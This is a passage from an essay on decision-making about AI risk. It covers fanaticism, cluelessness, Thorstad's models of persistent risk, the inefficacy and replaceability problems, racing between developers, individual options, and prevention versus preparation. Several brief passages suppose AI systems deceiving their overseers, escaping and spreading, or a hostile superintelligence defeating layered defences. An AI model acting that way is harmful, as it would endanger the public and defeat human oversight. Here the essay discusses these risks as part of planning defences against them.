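2. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 is surely better.
3. It is better again to save vastly more lives with a slightly smaller probability, and so on.
4. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.
5. After enough steps, the last gamble has almost no chance of saving anyone.

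It takes about 14 million steps to bring the probability below one in a million, but each step seems reasonable. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a very slightly smaller chance. Wilkinson concedes that many people would happily accept this. He also argues, among other things, that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He points to experiments in which people judged an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a completely safe one, and he thinks intuitions that poor shouldn't count for much against an argument.

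Bradley Monton, another philosopher, replies that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds like these. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, so gains and losses can average out across those choices.

People can work on AI risk without deciding who is right. The programme at the start had a one-in-a-million effect, which is far larger than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The stake was the eight billion people now alive, a number campaigners can't increase at will, whereas the mugger can increase his. Most of us already act on smaller chances without being called fanatical. For example, we wear seat belts on short drives, when the probability that the belt will save the wearer's life is well below one in a million.

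The problem affects anyone whose case for acting depends on counting trillions of future people. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If so, a long future isn't a remote possibility like the mugger's magic. But a donor needs to know how much *her* money changes the probability, and that change may be minute even if humanity's prospects are good. If she rejects fanaticism, she can check whether the effort still looks worthwhile when she counts only people alive today.

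### Where do the probabilities come from?

The figure "one in a million" may be little more than a guess, because no one has data on how often civilisations survive building superintelligence. Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024) explains why better evidence is hard to get. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could explain which materials would undergo fission and how a chain reaction would cause an explosion. Nobody can be so specific about superintelligence, because any route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing warning would also probably lead people to avert the disaster, and anyone who worked out a detailed route to extinction would be wise not to publish it.

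Working out the figure at which the decision would change can partly make up for the lack of a precise estimate. The $1 billion programme has to cut the risk by about 1 in 30,000 to match bednets, so its supporters need only explain why it would achieve more than that. Suppose that informed guesses range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The programme would then save between 8 million and 8,000 expected lives, so the guesses don't settle whether to fund it. A programme that costs $20 million and has the same range of effects has to save only about 5,400 expected lives to match bednets, so it is worth funding even at the bottom of the range.

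Guesses also tend to be too high. If a funder compares fifty proposals and picks the one with the highest estimate, she will often pick the one whose author overestimated the most. Yudkowsky thinks this bias is severe in AI safety, where a scheme that at first seems to have a 40 per cent chance of working has practically none, because so many unforeseen things can go wrong in a new field. He may be too pessimistic, but a funder could reasonably divide every estimate by ten and see which proposals are still worth paying for.

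### Help or harm?

An effort may also make things worse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separates simple and complex versions of this worry. In a simple case, holding a door open for a stranger might delay her by a few seconds and change whom she meets, and centuries later one of her descendants might start a war, but the delay might just as easily prevent one. According to *The Cluelessness Objection*, Greaves replies that we have no reason to expect random effects like these to be bad rather than good, so we can ignore them.

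In a complex case, there are systematic reasons on both sides, and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Nielsen's example is technology that connects brains to computers or otherwise makes people more intelligent:

- *For:* Some people think it would help against a rogue superintelligence. People who could think faster might notice sooner that a system was deceiving them, and would have less need to hand decisions over to it.
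- *Against:* It might create new opportunities for misuse. A government that could read or alter its citizens' thoughts would be very hard to remove, and a more intelligent terrorist would be more dangerous.

Suppose that funding this research would lower the risk of catastrophe by three in a million if the first argument is right and raise it by three in a million if the second is. Someone who gives the first argument a 60 per cent chance of being right expects the funding to save 4,800 lives, while someone who gives it 40 per cent expects the funding to cause 4,800 more deaths. Someone who can't say whether 40 or 60 is the better number can't use the test to decide. Unlike in the simple cases, this uncertainty doesn't make the reasons for and against funding cancel out.

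*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that even the simple cases are more troubling than she believes. If that is right, the difficulty affects every choice. Distributing bednets changes who is born and what they go on to do, and so does staying at home. The long-run effects of doing nothing are just as unclear as those of acting, so cluelessness is a poor argument for doing nothing.

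For AI, it makes sense to prefer efforts that face fewer serious objections, and to fund a small study before spending a lot. A study of how governments might misuse brain implants, for example, would cost far less than a programme to develop them, and it could show whether the argument for or against developing them is stronger. It also helps to choose efforts that people can undo, since repealing a reporting rule that turns out badly is easier than recalling a technology that everyone has copied.

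### What if the danger never ends?

It seems obvious that the more dangerous the world is, the more it is worth making it safer. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk can have the opposite effect. He starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which each century of human life has the same value v and humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

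v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks as they were. This adds fr to the probability of surviving the century. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what follows, which comes to v/r. So the reduction is worth

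fr × v/r = fv

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A fixed cut of one in a million is worth v/r divided by a million, where v is the value of a century of human life and r is the risk per century, so it is a hundred times less valuable if the risk is 20 per cent than if it is 0.2 per cent. This is because, if the danger persists, people who survive this century will probably die in one of the next few.

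The logistic curve describes how hard it is to change the probability of surviving this century, and Thorstad's model describes how much future the survivors can expect. These are separate considerations, so a pessimist may have to discount the value of effort for both.

Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the pessimist's argument. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, every reduction in risk is worth more, but high risk is an even greater disadvantage because it makes humanity less likely to reach the best centuries. Lowering the risk by a tenth in *every* century, starting from 20 per cent, is still worth only five-ninths of a century. Supposing that the danger is temporary does work. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. The next table, from *High risk, low reward*, gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's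 risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent a century until the danger ends.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 centuries** | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| **5 centuries** | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| **20 centuries** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| **50 centuries** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but who will be safe afterwards, should do almost anything to improve her chances of surviving. If she faces the same risk every day for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does today, and Thorstad thinks she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

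Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People worry about extinction because new technologies are so destructive, and later technologies will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts give too little detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more careful economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most pessimists fear technology, and assumes that societies will spend their money sensibly.

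Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, which is a large omission here. In MacAskill's account of how this could happen, people might give an AI system the job of enforcing a constitution, keep copies of it in many places, and use the original to check that later versions have kept the same goals. Once civilisation had invented every major technology, there would be no new ones to upset the arrangement. If this happened within a century, and the later risk were 0.1 per cent, the same cut in risk would be worth about 20 centuries by Thorstad's formula.

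MacAskill isn't very confident that it will happen. An institution that lasted forever could be a tyranny, which would make survival less valuable, and several such institutions with conflicting values might go on fighting. People who think nobody could control a superintelligence can't expect a controlled one to enforce a constitution, so they need some other reason to think the danger will pass. A permanent ban might provide one, but only if people could keep it in place for as long as anyone was able to build the banned system.

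The constant risk may also be much lower than pessimists think. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions an annual figure of 0.1 per cent, associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent gives humanity an expected future of about 1,000 years, and a risk ten times lower gives about 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, much longer than the 1,800 or so implied by averaging the two risks.

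Thorstad (2024) argues in a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that three common mistakes inflate the calculated value of reducing such risks, and that correcting them might even undermine the case for doing so. In both papers, he disputes the claim that this work is overwhelmingly important, a claim that rests on the vast number of people who might live in the future. But cutting a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent saves 160 million expected lives among people alive today, even if humanity dies out in the following century. The 8,000 expected lives saved by the research programme at the start also include only people alive today. That figure needs a small deduction for the chance that some other disaster kills everyone first, but it doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts after that.

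## Does one person's or one company's choice matter if others will go ahead anyway?

A research programme that saves 8,000 expected lives might employ a hundred people, and any of them could wonder whether her own work matters. She might think that her contribution is too small, or that someone just as good would replace her within a month if she left. People often confuse these thoughts, but either can be true without the other. A vote is only one among millions, but nobody else will cast it if the voter stays at home. The chief executive of a leading AI company may be replaceable despite making enormous decisions, because a successor might make nearly the same ones.

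The philosopher Jonathan Glover separated the two thoughts in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He began with a mistake people make about scale. A donation that saves one person looks like nothing beside a famine, but that person's life is worth as much as at any other time. Similarly, a nurse who stops her hospital from buying a faulty diagnostic AI helps its patients, whatever happens with superintelligence.

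It is harder to say why anyone should contribute when many acts together matter but no single act seems to affect anyone. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem.

### Every twenty-fifth chicken

Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and the order means 25 more chickens:

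1/25 × 25 = 1

So buying one chicken raises the butcher's expected orders by one chicken, just as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because doubling it halves the chance that a purchase triggers an order and doubles the size of that order.

The number of crates the butcher orders depends on the day's total sales, not on the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, he orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. If exactly 75 people buy, the order would have been one crate smaller without any one of them. Kagan allows an exception for people with unusually good information. A shopper with proof that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day would know that her purchase would not affect the order.

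Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that we often have information of this kind. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would therefore increase production only if it brought sales to exactly 18,001, and a customer who knows these figures knows that this will almost certainly not happen. The expected effect of buying a T-shirt is close to zero extra T-shirts, rather than one. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar slack, such as meat that passes its sell-by date at the wholesaler's. He compares this to an election in which one candidate has a reliable lead, so a single vote has practically no chance of deciding the result.

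The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies, in the blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), that the best arguments that an individual needn't bother apply equally to the group. The T-shirt business illustrates this. If a thousand regular customers stopped buying together, the owner would still print 20,000 shirts. To change his output, a campaign would have to bring him between about 2,000 and 4,000 extra buyers in a month. A group that large would have a reason to act even though none of its members had one alone, so Chappell's reply doesn't quite solve the problem. But it suggests recruiting enough people to change the outcome.

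There is also a limit to how far Budolfson's objection can go. If E(k) is the effect when k people act, the effect of n people acting is

E(n) − E(0) = [E(1) − E(0)] + [E(2) − E(1)] + … + [E(n) − E(n−1)]

If the total is large, some of the steps must be large, or there must be many small ones. Chappell argues similarly in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) that a system can't respond to large changes but never to small ones, because enough small changes make a large one. Budolfson is right that people shouldn't simply assume their own step is average. They should expect it to be average only if they have no idea where the thresholds are.

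### Helping without making a difference

Some contributions seem too small to trigger anything. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes a passage in which Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village at lunchtime. Each takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they return with moral scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice one missing bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch.

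Kagan doubts that an effect can be built from steps nobody could notice. Suppose a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and no single switch seems to make the pain worse. If somebody asks the victim after each switch is flipped whether he is in pain, he will say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must change somewhere, so at least one switch made a difference he could feel. According to *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023), the philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that this is the old paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. She thinks an unsolved paradox can't settle the question.

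Nefsky's own answer is that people can help without making a difference. In an example she takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. Pouring all the pints into a cart would relieve the men's suffering, but one pint gives each man only an extra drop. As Fanciullo explains Nefsky's view in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, adding a pint can help if it could be part of what relieves the suffering, and if the effort might still fail because too few people contribute. Feeding a parking meter for the hours after six, when parking is free, doesn't help anyone avoid a fine, because there was no risk of a fine for lack of coins.

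In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that other explanations of why people should contribute depend on something like this one. If the point of giving the water were only to express concern, holding up a sympathetic banner would do just as well.

Fanciullo objects by replacing the other donors with a single machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint now seems pointless, since it would give the men only an extra drop on top of either plenty or nothing. Yet Nefsky's conditions seem to hold, because the effort might still fail for lack of water. Nefsky could answer that the machine isn't a person and doesn't *act*. But Fanciullo then replaces it with 9,999 machines, each as likely to release its pint as a human donor would be. It is hard to see why someone should give her pint alongside people but not alongside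 machines that behave just like them.

This seems to me a strong objection to treating help as a reason independent of the chance of changing the result. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) suggest a way to keep Nefsky's idea. They accept that helping can be a reason, but they think its strength should be proportional to the contribution's expected benefit. Someone who agrees will use much the same test as Kagan.

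### A letter, a vote and a march

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, notes that petitions and protests raise the same problem as shopping. Suppose staff at an AI company are signing a letter asking for outside tests before each release. One employee thinks management will agree at some number of signatures up to 1,000, but has no idea which. If 400 colleagues have signed without success, her signature has about a 1 in 600 chance of being the one that changes management's decision. If the tests would save as many expected lives as the research programme, the minute she spends signing would save about 13 lives in expectation.

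Now suppose she knows that management will ignore anything short of 1,000 signatures, and only 50 people have signed. Budolfson's objection then applies, and her signature alone will almost certainly achieve nothing. She could still help to start what Glover calls a "spiral", in which each person who joins makes others more likely to join. If each signature brings in an average of r more, her signature leads to a total of 1/(1 − r), including her own, which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9.

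The value of a vote is easier to calculate. Suppose a million people vote and, judging from the polls, either candidate could win by up to 50,000 votes, with every margin equally likely. One vote then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. If the better candidate's AI policy is worth $100 to each of two million residents, the vote has an expected value of about $2,000. If reliable polls put one candidate 200,000 votes ahead, the vote is worth almost nothing, unless a narrower defeat would encourage the losing side to try again.

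A march looks more like the water cart, because no politician will notice one extra person. But if the police round their estimate to the nearest thousand, one marcher has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a thousand people to the figure in the newspapers. Even then, the higher figure often won't change any policy.

Judging each act by its expected value can also be too demanding. Nefsky compares Ms Lavish, who is constantly flying and driving for fun, with Ms Green, who lives very frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If a drive by Ms Lavish produces the same emissions and pleasure as one by Ms Green, then judged by expected value, either both drives are wrong or neither is. Most people would criticise only Ms Lavish, which suggests that we care how much someone does overall. Likewise, a campaigner who goes to ten marches has presumably done nothing wrong by missing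 the eleventh.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover's main example is a scientist who accepts a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that nobody should do such work but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams told a similar story about a chemist called George, whose likely replacement would be keener on the research than he is.

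Venkatesh points out that Kagan's reasoning can't help here. George's work might have a very large effect, so it isn't too small to matter. But if someone else is certain to do it anyway, George doesn't make that effect any more likely by accepting the work. Philosophers say that George's act *pre-empts* the other person's.

In practice, replacement is seldom certain. Let h be the harm that George's work would do, q the probability that someone else takes the job, and h′ the harm that the other person would do. By refusing, George reduces the expected harm by

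h − q × h′

If h and h′ are both 10 and q is 0.9, his refusal prevents 1 unit of harm. If the keener chemist would do 12 units, refusing adds 0.8 units. An AI researcher can make the same rough estimate before accepting a job, but it should also account for the job her replacement leaves. If he comes from another AI company, that company has to replace him too, and so on until someone joins from outside the field or a post stays empty. Refusing work therefore has more effect when few people can do it.

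Other companies can likewise offset one company's restraint. Venkatesh describes permit schemes for carbon emissions, where a firm that emits less leaves more permits for others to buy. The market for computer chips could work the same way. If a chipmaker can sell everything it produces, an AI company that cancels its order may simply let a rival have the chips sooner.

Sometimes two acts occur and either alone would have produced the same result, though neither is a backup for the other. Petersson (2018) gives the example of a journal that rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection. If both do, each reviewer can say that his verdict made no difference, but the two verdicts together did. If two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each can make the same excuse, but together they have still done harm.

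Glover also thinks people who say "someone else will" tend to forget the side effects of refusing:

- The scientist could do something useful instead, whereas the person who takes the weapons job might not have done so.
- A refusal on principle may influence colleagues, who would learn nothing from a candidate who had merely failed to get the job.
- Someone who turns the job down can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
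- A scientist who takes the job and deliberately works slowly has to deceive people every day, which may make him less honest in general and cost him his self-respect.

He concedes that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers may not influence anyone by refusing.

### If the leading developer stops

Suppose the leading AI company would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months, and its nearest rival in 15. If the leader stops for good and the rival doesn't change pace, the capability arrives three months later. If the leader stops for only six weeks, the delay is six weeks. In general, the delay is the length of the stop or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter.

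But the rival may well react. It might speed up because it can hire the leader's staff or buy its chips, or slow down because it no longer has anyone to chase. It might also copy the leader's safety standards. The figures below assume that the leader stops for good.

| What the rival does | When it reaches the capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the same pace** | Month 15 | 3 months |
| **Works 10% faster** | Month 13.6 | 1.6 months |
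| **Works 25% faster** | Month 12 | None |
| **Works 50% faster** | Month 10 | It arrives 2 months sooner |
| **Works 20% slower** | Month 18.75 | 6.75 months |
| **Keeps the same pace but adds two months of safety tests** | Month 17 | 5 months |

The rival would have to work 25 per cent faster to cancel the whole delay. That would be difficult for a company already working as fast as it can, but easier for one that mainly lacks chips. In the last row, the capability comes later and with better tests. A company that stops should publish what it is waiting for, because stopping quietly gives its rivals no standard to copy.

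### Should a careful developer race because careless ones will?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from replaceability, arguing that if someone is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it should be a developer who takes the danger seriously. The argument is reasonable, and it holds for some estimates of the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company builds the AI first and 30 per cent if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 20 per cent.

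However, racing leaves everyone less time for tests. If it raises the careful company's risk to 20 per cent and the careless one's to 40, the average with an even chance of winning is

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 per cent

and the careful company has achieved nothing by joining. If its chance of winning is only 30 per cent, the risk rises to 34 per cent, and it would have done better to stay out.

So the argument works only if the company stays much safer than its rivals while racing, has a good chance of winning, and does not make them much more reckless. There is some reason to doubt the first condition. In February 2026 Anthropic, which presents itself as a careful developer, weakened its promise to stop, partly because of competition. Any company can also think of itself as the careful one, but if five companies race because each thinks it is the safest, at least four are wrong.

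A developer also has choices between leading the race and leaving it, such as staying slightly behind the leader. It would still have recent models to study and might still influence regulators. This wouldn't directly make the dangerous capability arrive sooner, though the leader might speed up if it saw a rival close behind.

The argument that others will go ahead anyway justifies racing only against companies that won't stop. A company that sincerely accepts it should want a joint, verified stop even more than its rivals do. Venkatesh describes a similar trap in the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treats its workers better may lose orders to a harsher one. He thinks the solution may have to be political and collective. Kahn argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that when uncoordinated acts add up to serious harm, individuals have a duty to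 work toward effective governance. For a company in a race, that would include supporting rules that bind both it and its rivals.

### Complicity and integrity

Few people would excuse a hired killer because his client would otherwise have hired someone else. This suggests that it can be wrong to do something even when refusing would change nothing.

Complicity is one possible reason not to take part even if others will go ahead anyway. Budolfson is sceptical about the effect of buying one chicken, but he thinks that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights, even if the victim would have suffered just as much without him. He is more doubtful that a shopper is complicit in factory farming, because her purchase doesn't noticeably benefit the farms. An engineer who builds part of a dangerous system seems closer to the attacker than to the shopper, since she does some of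 the work herself. But she is complicit only if the project is wrong, which depends largely on how risky it is.

Williams made a different point about George, who is deeply opposed to chemical weapons. A theory that tells George to take the job treats this conviction as just one more item in the calculation, which Williams thought was an attack on George's integrity. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover discusses the argument as "the Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary person can at least refuse to let lies enter the world through him.

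Acting with integrity can harm other people, though. Suppose a safety researcher resigns from an AI company in disgust, and nobody who remains is willing to argue for delaying a release. Her resignation keeps her conscience clear but puts the public in more danger. Nye and colleagues think that reasons for purely symbolic acts, if there are any, are much weaker than reasons to do something that can actually help. That seems right when a great deal is at stake and staying doesn't require her to do anything clearly wrong. If her employer asked her to falsify a safety test, she should refuse even if a colleague would do it instead.

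### What individuals can do

Industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to a Stanford University finding cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). People outside the AI companies may therefore feel that they have no influence, but most of the ways to act don't involve building models. These differ considerably in what they require of other people.

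| Option | What has to be true for it to work | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose or refuse work** | An equally good replacement isn't available, or the choice influences others | Nobody |
| **Disclose wrongdoing** | Outsiders don't already know and can do something about it | A journalist, court or regulator |
| **Campaign** | Decision-makers respond to pressure, and the campaign can get past any slack | Many supporters |
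| **Vote** | The candidates differ on AI and the result is in doubt | Many voters |
| **Give money** | The project would otherwise go short | The people doing the work |
| **Prepare a household** | Supplies, savings or better habits would reduce the harm | Nobody |

Google's work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, is a good test of the first option. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and roughly a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The employees changed what Google did, but Palantir reportedly took over the work, and Google dropped its weapons promise in 2025. The protest delayed Google by several years but seems to have delayed the Pentagon much less.

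If one person doesn't disclose a problem, others are less likely to do it instead, because often only a few people have the information. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. This made it easier for other former employees to speak, but whether it made any AI system safer is less clear. Someone in a similar position should get legal advice before taking documents or talking to a reporter.

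The effect of a march is difficult to isolate, since people march when public opinion is already changing. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), the economist Andreas Madestam and his colleagues got around this by using rainfall to study the Tea Party rallies that conservatives held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Where it didn't rain, more people came, Republicans won more votes in the next year's elections, and members of Congress later voted more conservatively. Since the weather was down to chance, the rallies themselves probably caused much of the change. However, the Tea Party could work through one of the two main parties, and campaigners on AI may not be able to.

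There is no such evidence yet for the march for better AI safety in central London on 21 November 2026. Anthropic announced its six-week delay nine days later, but it had planned the delay before the march. July's open letter may have helped persuade the biggest companies to endorse a slower pace, though the attack on Hugging Face that month may well have influenced them more.

Campaigners can improve their chances by choosing where to work. Nye and colleagues recommend organising unions, lobbying decision-makers and getting voters to the polls in close elections, and they advise against arguing with hostile strangers on social media. Local decisions are also a good place to start. Daly suggests that before signing a contract for an AI system, a school board should publish what data the system needs and who can suspend it, and give the people affected time to object. A board that hears from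 twenty parents may well change the contract, whereas most of those parents could not expect to have that much influence by writing to an AI company.

Donations raise both of this section's problems. If a charity hires another safety researcher for every $100,000 it receives, a donor who gives $1,000 has about a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a hire, much like the shopper at the butcher's counter. But if a foundation has promised to cover any shortfall, the charity hires the same number of people whether she gives or not. Her contribution is then whatever the foundation does with the $1,000 it saves. She can ask the charity whether it has such a promise before she gives.

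A family can prepare without anyone else's agreement, and nobody else will do it for them. A few days' food and water would help if an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off the power. Relatives can agree on a code word in case a caller imitates one of their voices. Savings would help someone whose job disappeared. None of this makes an attack or a layoff less likely, and it would not protect against a superintelligence that killed everyone.

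## When should societies prevent harm from AI, and when should they prepare for it?

A family that stores water makes a power cut less harmful but no less likely. A government can try to make power cuts less likely by keeping AI that breaks into power stations out of attackers' hands, or it can reduce the harm they do by making sure that every hospital has a generator. It can't afford every measure, so it needs a way to compare them.

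### A simple model of the loss

Let p be the probability of a harmful event, D the damage it would do if nobody had any defences, and s the share of that damage that gets past the defences people do have. The expected loss is

p × s × D

Prevention lowers p, and preparation lowers s. If p is 0.5, s is 0.8 and D is 100, the expected loss, p × s × D, is 40. Cutting p by a tenth, to 0.45, saves 4, and so does cutting s by a tenth, to 0.72. Neither is better in general, so a government should start with whichever it can cut more cheaply.

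| Situation | p | s | Expected loss | Saved by cutting p by a tenth | Saved by cutting s by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both can change** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| **Nobody can change p** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | Not possible | 4 |
| **The event kills everyone** | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 5 | Not possible |
| **Prevention has already cut p** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If nobody can change p, only preparation is useful. Preparing for the aftermath is worthless if the event would kill everyone, so prevention is then the only useful option. In the last row, successful prevention has made preparation less valuable, because the same cut in s now saves 0.8 instead of 4. A government that spends less on preparation for this reason gives up five times as much as it thinks if p is really still 0.5.

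The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to this reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI catastrophes, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a serious problem for deciding how much to spend, but it matters less for choosing between prevention and preparation against the same event, because cutting p by a tenth reduces the expected loss as much as cutting s by a tenth, whatever p is. To choose, the government only has to make the still difficult estimate of the share by which each measure would reduce the loss.

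### Dikes and stockpiles

Economists have used a similar distinction since Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), which compared three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Self-protection, such as a burglar alarm that scares off thieves, makes the loss less likely, self-insurance makes it smaller, and market insurance pays compensation. Countries can seldom buy market insurance, so they mostly have to rely on the other two.

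*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) discusses the puzzle of why the most cautious people may not spend the most on prevention. In the standard model, someone who pays for prevention and suffers the loss anyway is worse off than if she had saved her money. If she has 100, spends 5 on prevention and then loses 60, she has 35 left instead of 40. If she had spent the 5 on preparation that reduced the loss to 40, she would have 55. A government that mainly fears the worst outcome may therefore prefer preparation. This reasoning fails if the worst outcome is extinction, because no one would be left to use the money saved.

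Prevention can make preparation easier. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) gives the example of an island that floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. The islanders can prepare by storing food in dry years to eat in a flood year. Without dikes, they must store 100 pounds in the single dry year between floods to have that much ready. With the lower dikes, they need to store only 20 pounds in each of five dry years, and with the higher dikes, only 10 pounds in each of ten.

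Prevention can be neglected when one ministry builds the dikes and another runs the stockpile. If the stockpile is large enough to make flood years as comfortable as other years, the dike ministry sees no benefit in having fewer floods, because the saving appears in the other ministry's budget. In the model, a country that can store food on these terms but doesn't coordinate the two ministries builds no dikes. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to give too little attention to reducing the chance of wars and other disasters. This result is theoretical, and real ministries sometimes coordinate. But responsibility is more divided in AI policy, since companies decide how safe their models are while hospitals and power companies pay for most of the defences.

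### Three layers of defence

Some preparation helps before a disaster has run its course. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild even if it does. For humanity to die out, all three have to fail:

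P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

*Defense in depth* points out that halving any one of these probabilities, whatever its size, halves the total. It also finds that it is usually best to spend a significant amount on every layer. That makes sense if the first measures in a neglected layer are cheap and later ones cost more.

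So preparation can help even with an event that could kill everyone. A government that can shut down data centres quickly may stop an escaped AI system before it has spread. Resilience can also help in some disasters. At any given time, a few people are spending months out of contact with the rest of the world, and some of them have several years' food, so a pandemic might not reach them.

A hostile superintelligence would be different, because it could look for survivors. It might also defeat every layer for the same reason, that it was better at planning than the people who built the defences. If each of three layers has a 10 per cent chance of failing, given that the one before it has failed, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the attacker can get through anything people build, the total rises to about 1.1 per cent, eleven times as much,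 and improving the ordinary defences barely reduces it. Only preventing such an attacker from existing would reduce the added 1 per cent.

The best kind of prevention depends on how the harm would start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate accidents, malicious acts and "commons" risks, in which many people do something they know to be harmful because they can't agree to stop. Tests and fail-safe designs may prevent an AI accident, but they do little against a terrorist who wants the system to do harm. A race between companies is a commons risk, so preventing it requires an agreement or a regulator.

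### Seven options, from most to least trajectory control

The measures available to societies require very different amounts of influence over how AI develops. The table ranks them from the most influence required to the least.

| Option | A real example | Who has to go along with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibit** | The European Union's ban on social scoring by AI | Everyone able to build or use the system in question |
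| **Delay** | US export controls on advanced chips | Suppliers of something that developers can't do without |
| **Set conditions** | New York's RAISE Act | Developers who want to do business there |
| **Change the order of technologies** | OpenAI's grants for cyber defence | Funders and researchers |
| **Harden targets** | Rewards for people who report software flaws | Whoever owns the targets |
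| **Adapt institutions** | Automatic halts in share trading | The institution and its regulator |
| **Compensate losers** | Levies on recording media that go to the music industry | A government able to collect the money |

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows how much the difficulty of a ban depends on what it covers. Its first bans, which have applied since February 2025, include one on scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported that an amending law would add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December. European governments can enforce these bans without other countries' agreement because they cover particular uses within Europe, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to bind every country able to build it.

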